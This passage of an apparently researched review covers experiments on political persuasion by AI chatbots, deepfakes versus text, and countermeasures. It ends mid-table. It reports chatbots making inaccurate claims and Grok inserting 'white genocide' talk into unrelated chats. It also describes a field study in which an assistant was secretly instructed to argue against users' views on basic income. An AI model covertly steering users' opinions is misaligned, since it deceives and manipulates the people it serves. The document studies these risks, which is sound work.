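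On this account, false claims are a side effect of making many claims. To test whether falsehood itself persuades, the researchers told one LLM to make up information. It became no more persuasive, but the test was weak because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides stronger evidence. In its experiments with expert persuaders, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants could hardly tell them apart, since the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. A campaign therefore gains little persuasive power by lying deliberately, but careless errors also do little to make it less persuasive.

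Chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more of these errors. Lin and colleagues used an LLM that could search the internet to score the chatbots' statements for accuracy from 0 to 100. The pro-Trump chatbot scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris one. The right-wing candidates' chatbots also scored lower in Canada and Poland, but by only about 5 or 6 points. The team also asked 12 other LLMs to reply to American participants' opening statements, and all of them were less accurate when arguing for Trump. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models have more accurate information about one side than about the other. Gordon Pennycook, another senior member of the team, told Waldron that the pattern matches findings that right-wing social media users share more inaccurate information.

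The fact-checking LLM agreed well with professional fact-checkers on a set of 207 articles, and a panel balanced between Democrats and Republicans generally accepted its verdicts on the chatbots' statements. But some of its scores reflect bias as well as falsehood. It gave 0 out of 100 to both a passage praising Trump's integrity and one praising Harris's transparency, partly because both were subjective. A referee asked in the *Peer Review File* whether a claim that a president did an effective job counts as a fact. The 22.5-point gap is therefore good evidence that the pro-Trump chatbot was less accurate, but it does not show how many statements were false.

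### Against expert human persuaders

In early comparisons between LLMs and people, the human persuaders were ordinary survey participants. In a series of experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions compared leading LLMs with much stronger human persuaders. They ran a persuasion tournament with 1,154 members of the public and hired the top performers. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000 for the best results.

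All of them held text conversations with members of the public, whose opinions the researchers measured on a 0–100 scale before and after. The table shows each group's effect relative to a conversation on a neutral topic, and how much further the AI moved opinion.

| Persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
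| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual debater or member of the public was shown to do better than the AI. For coaching, 43 of the debaters returned and spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far they had shifted each earlier partner, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement of about one point was not statistically significant. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with the various human groups.

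The AI's advantage disappeared in a further condition, where it had to write at roughly the coached debaters' length and speed. Before, it had written 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words. Under the new limits, the AI did as well as the debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

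This supports the explanation based on factual claims, although the restriction changed the length, the speed and the number of claims at once. Other results from the same experiments suggest that the claims mattered most. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. Persuasiveness was also more closely linked to the number of claims than to the number of words. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans was no longer statistically significant.

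The tie may matter as much to campaigns as the AI's lead, because a voter who gets a political text from a stranger is unlikely to read a 294-word reply. At the length people normally text, the AI was about as persuasive as an excellent debater. Matching one would still be a large gain for a campaign, which can't have a champion debater text every voter but can run as many copies of an LLM as it can pay for. The human persuaders also had handicaps that real volunteers might not. They could not paste in prepared answers, and they were talking to strangers, while many volunteers text people they know.

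In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies once more. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. Together with the one-month results, this suggests that roughly 40% of a chatbot's effect on opinion remains after a month and about 15% after five to ten months. A campaign would therefore do best to hold its conversations shortly before the vote.

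### Against campaign advertisements

Comparing chatbots with advertisements from separate studies is risky because the participants, issues and questions differ. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested both in one experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025 they showed some participants a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay in-state college tuition, and had others discuss the policy with one of four LLMs. The video raised the share supporting the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points. In a similar comparison that Chen, Kalla and colleagues ran with an older LLM for their 2025 study, a chatbot and a video were about equally persuasive.

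The second issue was the minimum wage. The chatbots argued against an increase and raised opposition by 13.6 points. A technical fault replaced the video with a blank screen, so the researchers used the video's result from their earlier study. Adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants lowered that result from 9.7 points to 5.9. The comparison on tuition is therefore more reliable.

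Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive LLM on both issues, and xAI's Grok 4 was among the least persuasive, but all four beat the video on tuition. Chen, Kalla and Le also tried the facts-and-evidence instruction from the British experiments, word for word, and found no overall benefit. It made almost no difference to Claude and reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. Perhaps newer LLMs use plenty of facts without prompting, although that would not explain why GPT-4.1 got worse. The result shows that telling a chatbot to use facts does not reliably make it more persuasive, but it does not refute the link between claims and persuasion.

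Participants also spent more time with the chatbots. In a typical conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns, which takes several minutes to read and answer, while the video lasted less than a minute. The chatbots' effect on views about tuition was 1.5 times the video's, so a video would move as many people if its audience were 50% larger and equally attentive. Campaigns can easily buy such an audience, but hardly anyone accepted the invitation to talk with a chatbot in the 2025 study's trial on Meta's platforms.

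### From opinions to actions

Most of these experiments measure what people say, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether chatbots can also get people to act. They assigned each of 14,779 British adults to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and had an LLM talk with them for about seven minutes. To be counted, participants who agreed to sign then had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and accept emails from the organisation behind the petition.

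Compared with conversations on a neutral topic, conversations about the petition raised the share of people who signed it by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Letting the LLM choose among the other seven raised signing by 23.7 points. Instructing it to provide facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing more, as did leading them from small commitments to larger ones.

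As in the first experiment, how far a strategy changed opinions did not correlate significantly with how many signatures it produced (r = 0.18 across the eight strategies). Every strategy increased signing, so chatbots can influence behaviour, but their ranking by opinion change is a poor predictor of their ranking by action.

The effect on elections depends on which voters a campaign targets. If someone always votes, changing their preference changes their vote, so experiments on opinions are informative about them. With supporters who may not vote, the campaign instead needs to get them to the polls. The nearest evidence on this from these experiments is Lin and colleagues' results on stated likelihood of voting, but people can easily say they are likely to vote and then not do it. An LLM that uses many facts about tax policy could be the best choice for persuading regular voters but a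 poor one for getting supporters to vote.

Petition signing is also an imperfect stand-in for voting. Participants could sign within minutes of the conversation, while the LLM's arguments were fresh, whereas a vote usually comes days or weeks later. The last experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* shows why this delay matters. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. No comparable experiment has yet checked whether people voted after a chatbot conversation.

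### What the conversations leave out

People in the British experiments averaged seven exchanges when two would have earned the fee, which suggests that chatbots can hold people's attention once a conversation starts. But participants in all these experiments had signed up for paid surveys. A referee in the *Peer Review File* for Lin and colleagues' article noted that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may also be more open to its arguments. In an exploratory analysis of the Canadian data, people who trusted AI more shifted further, which gives this concern some support. Velez and colleagues moved opinion by 0.36 SD with an openly persuasive conversation, but found little effect when they slipped the same cause into people's everyday use of an assistant for eight weeks.

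It is less clear how far participants knew that someone was trying to persuade them. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) reports that people in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew. However, the study's supplementary material shows that the researchers told the American participants that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental" and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, then explained the persuasion afterwards. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the researchers did not tell people whether their partner was a human or a machine. The large effects therefore do not depend on people knowing they are talking to an advocate, and the experiments cannot show how much an open warning would reduce them.

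No participant talked with a chatbot from each side. In a real campaign, a voter may talk with one candidate's chatbot for ten minutes and later do the same with the other's, seeing advertisements and news in between. The American results suggest that the two effects would not cancel exactly, because the pro-Harris chatbot moved its opponents more than twice as far as the pro-Trump one did. It is unknown how a second conversation would change the effect of the first. If one side's arguments offset the other's, the campaign that reached more people would have the advantage. The companies that build the LLMs could also have an advantage, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

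## Experiments with deepfakes, and with the same falsehood as text

The chatbot experiments tested arguments, which a voter can weigh and dispute, while a deepfake supplies apparent evidence. Much of the alarm about deepfakes rests on what media researchers call the realism heuristic, the idea that people trust video more than text because it looks more like real life. Testing this idea requires giving people the same content in different formats, which few researchers have done.

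### Genuine video against its transcript

In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) report two survey experiments with 7,609 Americans, using 48 real political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each item, a participant watched the video, read a transcript or received nothing, then said whether the message seemed believable and whether they agreed with it.

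Believing a message and being persuaded by it are separate outcomes. In MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, David Rand, one of the researchers, illustrates the difference with a stain remover advertisement. How strongly viewers believe the stain really came out need not match how much they want to buy the product.

Participants were modestly more likely to believe that something had happened when they saw it on video than when they read about it. For attitudes and behaviour, video's advantage was only a third as large. Still, "minimal" understates the advantage in relative terms, because a video changed people roughly twice as much as its transcript did, compared with no information. Age, party and political knowledge made little difference. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites small advantages like this as a reason to doubt that human persuaders would do much better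 against the AI on camera.

Like other survey experiments, this one cannot measure reach. Rand thinks a video may get the attention of someone who would scroll past text, and Tappin adds that a small advantage could add up on platforms such as TikTok, where video reaches a much bigger audience.

### A fabricated scandal in several formats

Fake videos might be more effective than genuine ones because their makers can choose the most damaging content, or less effective because something about them may look wrong. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, tested this with invented scandals about Elizabeth Warren, a senator who had sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020. They filmed a professional Warren impersonator and worked with industry partners to turn the performances into deepfakes. They kept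 the scripts plausible and modelled them on real "hot mic" scandals, in which a microphone catches a politician's unguarded remark.

In autumn 2020, a nationally representative sample of about 5,700 Americans scrolled through a feed of real news stories. For some, the feed also contained a fake scandal about Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio recording or a text headline. Others saw a skit in which an impersonator openly played Warren, a campaign attack ad, or no scandal.

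According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the fake scandal deceived 42% of people as video, 44% as audio and 42% as text. An earlier draft, which Nieman Lab covered, gives 47%, 48% and 43%. In that draft, people count as deceived if they were more confident that the clip was real than that it was fake. By that definition the skit deceived 30%, so many participants must have been guessing or barely looking, and the deepfake's realism accounts for perhaps 17 of the video's 47 points.

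Barari and colleagues also asked people how warmly they felt towards Warren on a scale from 0 to 100. In the draft, people who saw the deepfake rated her 4.5 points lower than people who saw no scandal, and 2.9 points lower than people who read the headline. The second difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the researchers treat it as no effect. But the estimates imply that the headline lowered Warren's rating by only about 1.6 points, roughly a third of the video's effect. Video could therefore do more damage than text, despite the finding that the two are equally believable. The deepfake's effect was not significantly larger than that of the attack advertisement, which any campaign could have made decades ago.

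In *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) had a first-year undergraduate make damaging deepfakes of Irish politicians with tools that anyone can find online, to see what an amateur could do. The targets were Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader. Then 443 people in Ireland read, heard or watched an invented story alongside true ones.

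*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6% of those who read the story as text said they remembered the event, which never happened. The figure was 14% for audio or video and 25% for a better-looking video that the student made with a paid service. These are small numbers of people, since 6% is fewer than ten participants if the groups were about equal in size.

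The paid-service video reduced people's desire to vote for Harris by 23% and the audio version reduced it by 31%, although Murphy and colleagues' abstract reports a fall of up to 20%. These percentages measure how strongly people agreed that they would vote for Harris, not the share of voters he would have lost. No version of the McDonald story had any effect. The researchers concluded that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than plain text.

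*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people and several fakes about an invented politician, each suggesting a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. The fake videos did substantial damage to participants' attitudes, emotions and voting intentions, but the text-only fakes did not.

### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from treating belief in the falsehood and damage to the politician as one outcome. The best-known result from Barari and colleagues is that people believed the falsehood about equally in each format. Their estimate for feelings towards the politician was in the same direction as Dan's finding, but it was too imprecise to rule out chance.

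Wittenberg and colleagues found the reverse with genuine clips, where video's advantage was larger for belief than for attitudes. The difference may be due to flaws in the fakes, which could remove the extra credibility that genuine video has. *Unmasking Illusions* (2024) describes an experiment in which people distinguished real political speeches from fabricated ones more accurately with sound and pictures than with text alone. A suspicious viewer can check a face and a voice for signs of fakery, but a headline has neither.

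The content also differed. A transcript of an advertisement preserves almost all of its case for a policy, but watching a politician insult someone probably affects people more than reading that it happened.

Dan's politician did not exist, so participants had only the fake to go on, while most Americans in 2020 would already have had a view of Warren. That could explain why Dan's effects were larger overall. It doesn't explain why text failed, because text about unfamiliar matters can be very persuasive, as Goldstein and colleagues found with propaganda articles. But they measured agreement with a claim, not feelings about a person. In the Irish experiment, the same student made fakes of both politicians, and only Harris suffered. Each politician had only one story, so it's impossible to tell whether the person or the story made the difference, but the choice of scandal evidently mattered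 at least as much as the choice of format.

The quality of the fakes also varied, and most were crude by the standards of 2026. Better tools nearly doubled the rate of false memories in Ireland. In June 2026, Amacher, Banner and colleagues reported a test with more recent tools in *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*. They asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional housing measure, showed them a real or an AI-generated video arguing for or against it, and asked again. Only 16.4% of those who saw a synthetic video identified it as one, even after the researchers told them it might be fake. Participants judged 58.7% of the synthetic videos to be real, slightly more than the 56.5% for all videos, so they could not usefully tell real videos from synthetic ones.

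Amacher and colleagues also conclude that deepfakes influence opinion as effectively as real video, but their design supports this only weakly. They measured how much each person's opinion changed but not in which direction, so someone who moved away from the video's position counts as influenced by it. They also had no control group. Without a text version, the experiment can't show whether better fakes now persuade people more than text does.

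Plausibility also affects whether people spot a deepfake. In a second task, Barari and colleagues asked participants to sort eight news videos into real and fake. Only 21% spotted a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% spotted one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation before the election. Christopher Lucas, one of the researchers, argues that the more controversial a clip's content is, the less credible the clip becomes and the less likely it is to cause a scandal.

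### Damage without belief

Lucas's argument depends on the assumption that a fake does no harm to people who reject it. Michael Hameleers and three colleagues tested that assumption in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). They surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week in 2021, according to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026).

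Some American participants watched a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol. Some Dutch participants watched one in which Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, delivered an extreme anti-immigrant monologue. The others saw genuine speeches. In both countries, people rated the deepfakes as far less believable than the genuine speeches, but still thought worse of the politician after watching them.

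Opinions of the politicians fell most among their own supporters, mostly because opponents' opinions were already low. Participants' political views did not change, so Americans who saw the Pelosi clip became no more sympathetic to the riot. Among Americans, seeing the clip twice lowered opinions further but did not make the clip more believable. By the end of the week, opinions had mostly recovered in both countries.

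This suggests that a deepfake released a month before the vote would probably do little lasting harm, while one released in the last two days could still hurt its target when people vote. The experiment left out the news coverage and replies that would surround such a clip in a real campaign, and these could prolong or shorten the damage. Murphy and colleagues also found no measurable effect in a follow-up a week later, but they had already told their participants which stories were false. Their result is therefore evidence that a clear explanation works, but little evidence of how quickly a fake's effect fades.

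These averages don't prove that a fake harms people who disbelieve it. Suppose 30% of viewers believed the Pelosi clip and came to dislike her, while the other 70% dismissed it and felt no different. Average belief would be low and average opinion of Pelosi would fall, even though the clip affected only the people it fooled.

Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, looked for a link between credibility and false belief within individuals. In spring 2023 they showed 802 Austrians one of four versions of a clip of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The first was genuine interview footage in which she spoke about the importance of Christian values in Europe. The second was the same footage with a caption claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. For the third, a cheapfake, the researchers spliced in audio from other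 interviews. For the fourth, a deepfake, they hired a voice imitator and used a phone app to match von der Leyen's lips to the new words. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7, where a higher integrity score is better for von der Leyen.

| Version of the clip | Credibility of the clip | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
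| Genuine, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

The article gives the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but all three of its confidence intervals for that figure imply 2.73, so 2.37 is probably a typo.

Participants found the deepfake the least credible of the four clips, but those who saw it believed its false claim more and thought less of von der Leyen than those who saw the genuine clip. Weikmann and colleagues tested whether differences in credibility explained the differences in false belief and found no sign that they did. They suspect that viewers remember the sight and sound of a statement after forgetting why it seemed doubtful. The evidence is tentative because the key question nearly repeated what the fakes had just stated, so some answers may be recall rather than belief, and because the researchers questioned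 people only once.

Other experiments also suggest that deepfakes heighten viewers' emotions. Kang and Valadez (2025) found this effect in *Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact*, which pooled 24 experiments with 20,685 people in ten countries.

### Deepfakes and cheapfakes

If a deepfake can do harm without convincing anyone, the realism that AI provides may matter less than what the politician appears to say. Ordinary editing can sometimes change that too. In the Austrian experiment, the cheapfake produced at least as much false belief as the deepfake. Only the deepfake reduced von der Leyen's integrity rating significantly compared with the genuine clip, but the deepfake and cheapfake ratings differed by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, which could be due to chance. Dan likewise found that fake videos did damage whether they were made with AI or conventional editing.

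Genuine footage with a false caption can be even more credible, because the footage has no flaws to notice. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, tested this in December 2023 with 982 Americans, using mocked-up news articles about two false stories. One was that a missile had hit flight MH370, the Malaysian airliner that vanished in 2014, and the other was that Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy had reached a peace deal. Each story appeared as text alone, with an AI-generated picture, or with real video from another context.

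For MH370, the format made no difference. For the peace deal, the real video was significantly more credible than text, and people were more willing to engage with the story. AI-generated pictures rarely did better than text on either subject. A plausible reason is that forgers have plenty of genuine footage of Putin and Zelenskyy to use, but nobody has footage of MH370's last moments.

Other comparisons have had conflicting results. *Unmasking Illusions* describes a study in which people were more likely to fall for and share video deepfakes than cheapfakes, while Weikmann and colleagues cite one in which a cheapfake was more credible. The choice of clips probably explains much of this difference, since most experiments use only one or two. AI does give a forger more freedom, because a cheapfake needs existing footage or audio that can be edited to suit the purpose. But existing experiments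 give little reason to think that voters are safer encountering a cheapfake than a deepfake.

### The IPIE meta-analysis

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), for which Valenzuela and Herasimenka wrote their policy playbook, drew a broader conclusion about text and images in its 2026 report, *Confronting Misinformation Produced by Generative AI*. The report is a meta-analysis, which converts the results of many studies into a common unit and pools them. It combines 60 effect estimates from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* lists the meta-analysis's main findings.

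The more recent the study, the more accurate and credible participants tended to find AI-generated false text, while scepticism towards visual fakes, including deepfakes, has grown. Valenzuela and Herasimenka write that people now often find false AI-generated text more believable than true information. They think crude AI pictures, such as hands with seven fingers, have taught the public to be wary of images, while people who rely on chatbots for everyday questions find it hard to distrust the same tools when they are wrong. They therefore call text the most immediate and persuasive risk from generative AI.

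The finding about text is plausible and fits the experiments by Bai and colleagues, in which nearly all readers took AI messages for human ones. The trend for visuals is harder to interpret, because a change between older and newer studies could come from better public judgement or from different clips, topics or questions. The 60 estimates are also divided among text, visuals, corrections and labels, so there are few for any single trend.

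Experiments on deepfakes also lag behind the technology. Barari and colleagues collected their data in 2020 and published in 2025, and Hameleers and his team took from 2021 to 2026. A 2026 meta-analysis of published studies therefore describes how people reacted to fakes from several years earlier. Participants in the study by Amacher and colleagues saw newer videos and could identify hardly any of them, so scepticism may not keep pace. Valenzuela and Herasimenka note that research takes years while AI changes within months, and that nearly all the studies come from the United States and Western Europe.

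Specialists don't share the IPIE's ranking. *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) reports that 54 experts rated the threat from video deepfakes at 6.19 on a seven-point scale, followed by audio (5.91), images (5.74) and text (5.57). For politics, the rating for video rose to 6.31, but on average the experts rated text highest for health and audio highest for finance. The gaps between formats are modest, given that answers varied by more than a point around each average. A small survey of opinions is also weaker evidence than experiments, but a threat rating can reflect reach and emotional force, which a credibility rating leaves out.

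That omission limits the meta-analysis's relevance to elections, because it measures how accurate or credible people find a falsehood, not how they vote. In the Austrian experiment, the genuine clip with a false caption was the most credible of the misleading clips and did no detectable harm, while the deepfake was the least credible and did the most. Ranking the formats by credibility would have nearly reversed their order by harm. The IPIE's results are therefore good evidence that people accept false AI-written text, but weak evidence that it moves more voters than fake video does.

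The stronger evidence that AI-written text changes political opinions comes from experiments that measured opinions directly, including those on persuasive conversations. Most of the IPIE's studies tested static text, so Valenzuela and Herasimenka expect its estimates to be too low. They may be right about chatbots' power to persuade, but much of that power comes from accurate claims, so it would be a mistake to count a chatbot's persuasive effects as effects of misinformation.

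### Corrections, warnings and labels

In the IPIE's review, the countermeasure that worked most consistently was giving people corrective information before they saw a falsehood, such as a brief explanation of how AI systems generate content, a reminder that these systems make mistakes, or a prompt to think about accuracy. This lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the typical person who received the information would give a falsehood a lower credibility rating than about 57% to 67% of the people who did not.

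Lower credibility does not guarantee less influence. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, in which a misleading AI-generated article affected participants' reasoning regardless of whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. A warning beforehand reduced their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's effect. Debunking the article afterwards did reduce its effect, but only a warning and a debunking together removed it entirely. In the three-wave deepfake study, tips on spotting false news had almost no effect.

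Fact-checks of deepfakes have had mixed results. In the three-wave study, a point-by-point correction straight after the video made people even less likely to believe it but did not repair the politicians' reputations. In Dan's experiment, a journalistic fact-check substantially reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it. The results may differ because viewers of the Pelosi and Buma clips mostly doubted them already, so a correction gave them little new reason to think better of the politician. Dan's participants knew nothing else about the invented politician, so the fact-check removed their only reason for disliking him or her.

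The format of the falsehood seems to matter less to how well a correction works. Hameleers and van der Meer found that fact-checks lowered the credibility of text, AI-generated pictures and miscaptioned video by about the same amount. If so, fact-checkers would not need a separate method for each.

Labels are less dependable. The IPIE found that labels marking content as AI-generated or possibly misleading reduced credibility modestly on average, but the results varied widely. Valenzuela and Herasimenka attribute the variation to differences in design, wording, timing and source, and warn that a badly made label can have no effect or even backfire. Voters need to know whether content is true, and marking it as AI-generated leaves that open, whereas marking it as possibly misleading gives them a reason to doubt it.

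## Field experiments: AI persuasion in everyday use

Survey experiments deliver a message to nearly all participants, so they measure only whether people accept it, the second of Zaller's two steps. In everyday life the first step, receiving the message, can also fail, because a voter can delete a text or never discuss politics with a chatbot.

A chatbot's reach and its effect are connected. People who follow politics closely are the most likely to start a conversation about it, but Velez and colleagues point out that their views tend to be the hardest to change. Suppose half of all voters are politically engaged, and 10% of them talk with a campaign's chatbot, which changes the votes of 2% of those it talks with. Only 2% of the other half talk with it, but it changes the votes of 10% of those. Overall, 0.2% of votes change. Multiplying the average reach (6%) by the average effect (6 percentage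 points) gives 0.36%, nearly twice the true figure. A calculation that combines an effect measured in a survey with a separate estimate of reach can therefore be too high even if both numbers are right.

A field experiment can avoid this problem by measuring both steps together, in the same people.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

The companies that run chatbots could instruct them to steer users. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, which was easy to notice. To test what a subtler attempt would achieve, Velez and colleagues built their own assistant on two existing LLMs, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. It had web search, file uploads and a voice mode, much like commercial chatbots.

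Researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants used an AI assistant for at least four weeks while it behaved normally on the subject the researchers planned to test. They could also import their preferences from the chatbot they already used. In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups.

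The researchers gave the assistant used by 1,422 people a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income. When a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation, the assistant was to add one or two sentences making its case, at most once per conversation. Otherwise it was to leave the subject alone. Another 1,106 people kept the unmodified assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while the other two groups chatted about autumn. The researchers paid every participant $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

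They chose basic income to give hidden persuasion a good chance of working, because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits naturally into everyday talk about work and money. The table shows how far each approach moved people towards the side the AI argued for, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
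| Attitudes, in standard deviations (SD) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Attitudes, on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Hypothetical ballot on $1,500 a month | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |

The effect of the hidden arguments on attitudes is only just statistically significant in a one-sided test. The effect on the ballot question can't be distinguished from zero. The researchers also asked about basic income in seven weekly surveys during the treatment and detected no effect in any of them.

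Timing explains some of the tenfold gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation right after it ended, when some of the hidden arguments were already weeks old. If about 40% of that effect lasted a month, as in the chatbot experiments that followed up with participants, it would shrink to about 0.14 SD, still four times the effect of the hidden arguments.

### Why the hidden arguments did so little

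Many participants never received the message. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the modified assistant had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen a mention, which would have taken another 11 weeks without these changes. Some mentions were too hedged to count as arguments, and only 44% of the group had a conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side.

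The rarity of the modified assistant's arguments roughly halved its effect, while their weakness reduced it about fivefold. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who received an argument because of the instruction by dividing the average effect by the share of people in that group, about half. The result is 0.068 SD, a fifth of the open conversation's 0.36. The sentences naming basic income came to 54 words in a typical conversation with the modified assistant, compared with 212 in the open one.

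More exposure also didn't lead to more persuasion. The researchers replayed each person's conversations from before the treatment to predict who would give the assistant the most openings to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the first group's views moved no further than the second's. This is only weak evidence that repetition doesn't persuade people in general, because even the most exposed group averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks.

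The effect of the hidden arguments may also have faded quickly. Among people who had an opening to discuss basic income within 24 hours of the final survey, the effect was 0.099 SD. When the researchers widened the window to seven days, it fell to 0.059 SD. People chose when to have those conversations, so the drop could instead reflect differences between the people in each group. But if the effect does fade within days, a company trying to influence a vote would gain most from inserting the arguments just before the election.

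Poor instructions or weak models are an unlikely explanation. In a separate paid survey, a single persuasive conversation with DeepSeek moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 SD, and one with Claude moved them by 0.82 SD. In an earlier trial on the platform, researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For some participants, a hidden instruction told the assistant to argue that social media is good for mental health. For the others, the assistant had to give a balanced account.

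People who talked with the one-sided assistant became 0.17 SD more favourable to social media. The gap was 0.10 SD three weeks later and no longer detectable after about nine weeks. Concealment therefore does not stop an assistant from persuading people who are already discussing the subject, such as voters asking it about a ballot measure.

Participants with the modified assistant agreed slightly more than those with the normal one that it felt biased and was trying to persuade them, by 0.12 and 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also 0.13 points less willing to recommend it and 0.14 points less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this could drive customers away. But these shifts are small, and a company determined to influence a close election might accept them. The two groups trusted the assistant about equally and sent it similar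 numbers of messages, but the researchers were paying participants to stay, so the message counts are weak evidence about whether people would have left.

### How far the result applies

Some features of the experiment made hidden persuasion easier than usual. Basic income is an obscure issue in American politics, and politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, so party loyalty gave participants little reason to resist. The payments and suggested questions also created opportunities for persuasion that ordinary use would not. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election.

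Other features of the experiment made persuasion harder. The researchers kept the instruction restrained to avoid suspicion. They did not give the assistant biased sources or train the models to be more persuasive, although such training had raised the effect of some models in the British experiments. Participants had used the assistant for only a few weeks and knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. The researchers add that a company could steer users towards the left or right in general, which would provide far more opportunities to persuade than a single policy does. It would also change answers on many subjects, making the steering easier for outsiders to detect.

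The sample leaned Democratic and voted more often than registered voters in the three states. Velez and colleagues also cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the first effect was so small, so the experiment did not measure how long either effect on basic income lasted. The 1 pp estimate is probably too high for a presidential race, but it could be too low for an obscure ballot measure if a company were willing to push harder.

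### The price of a persuaded voter

A company that owns a popular assistant already has an audience, but a campaign has to pay for one. In Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, the published estimate by Chen and colleagues is $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for a chatbot and $100 for traditional methods. An earlier version of their article, with a top figure of $74, shows how they calculated it:

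*cost per persuaded voter = cost of one exposure ÷ share of those exposed who are still persuaded a month later*

The researchers counted a conversation as an exposure to the chatbot and tried three ways of getting people to have one. For traditional campaigning, the exposure was an unskippable YouTube advertisement.

| Exposure | Cost of one exposure | Share still persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter |
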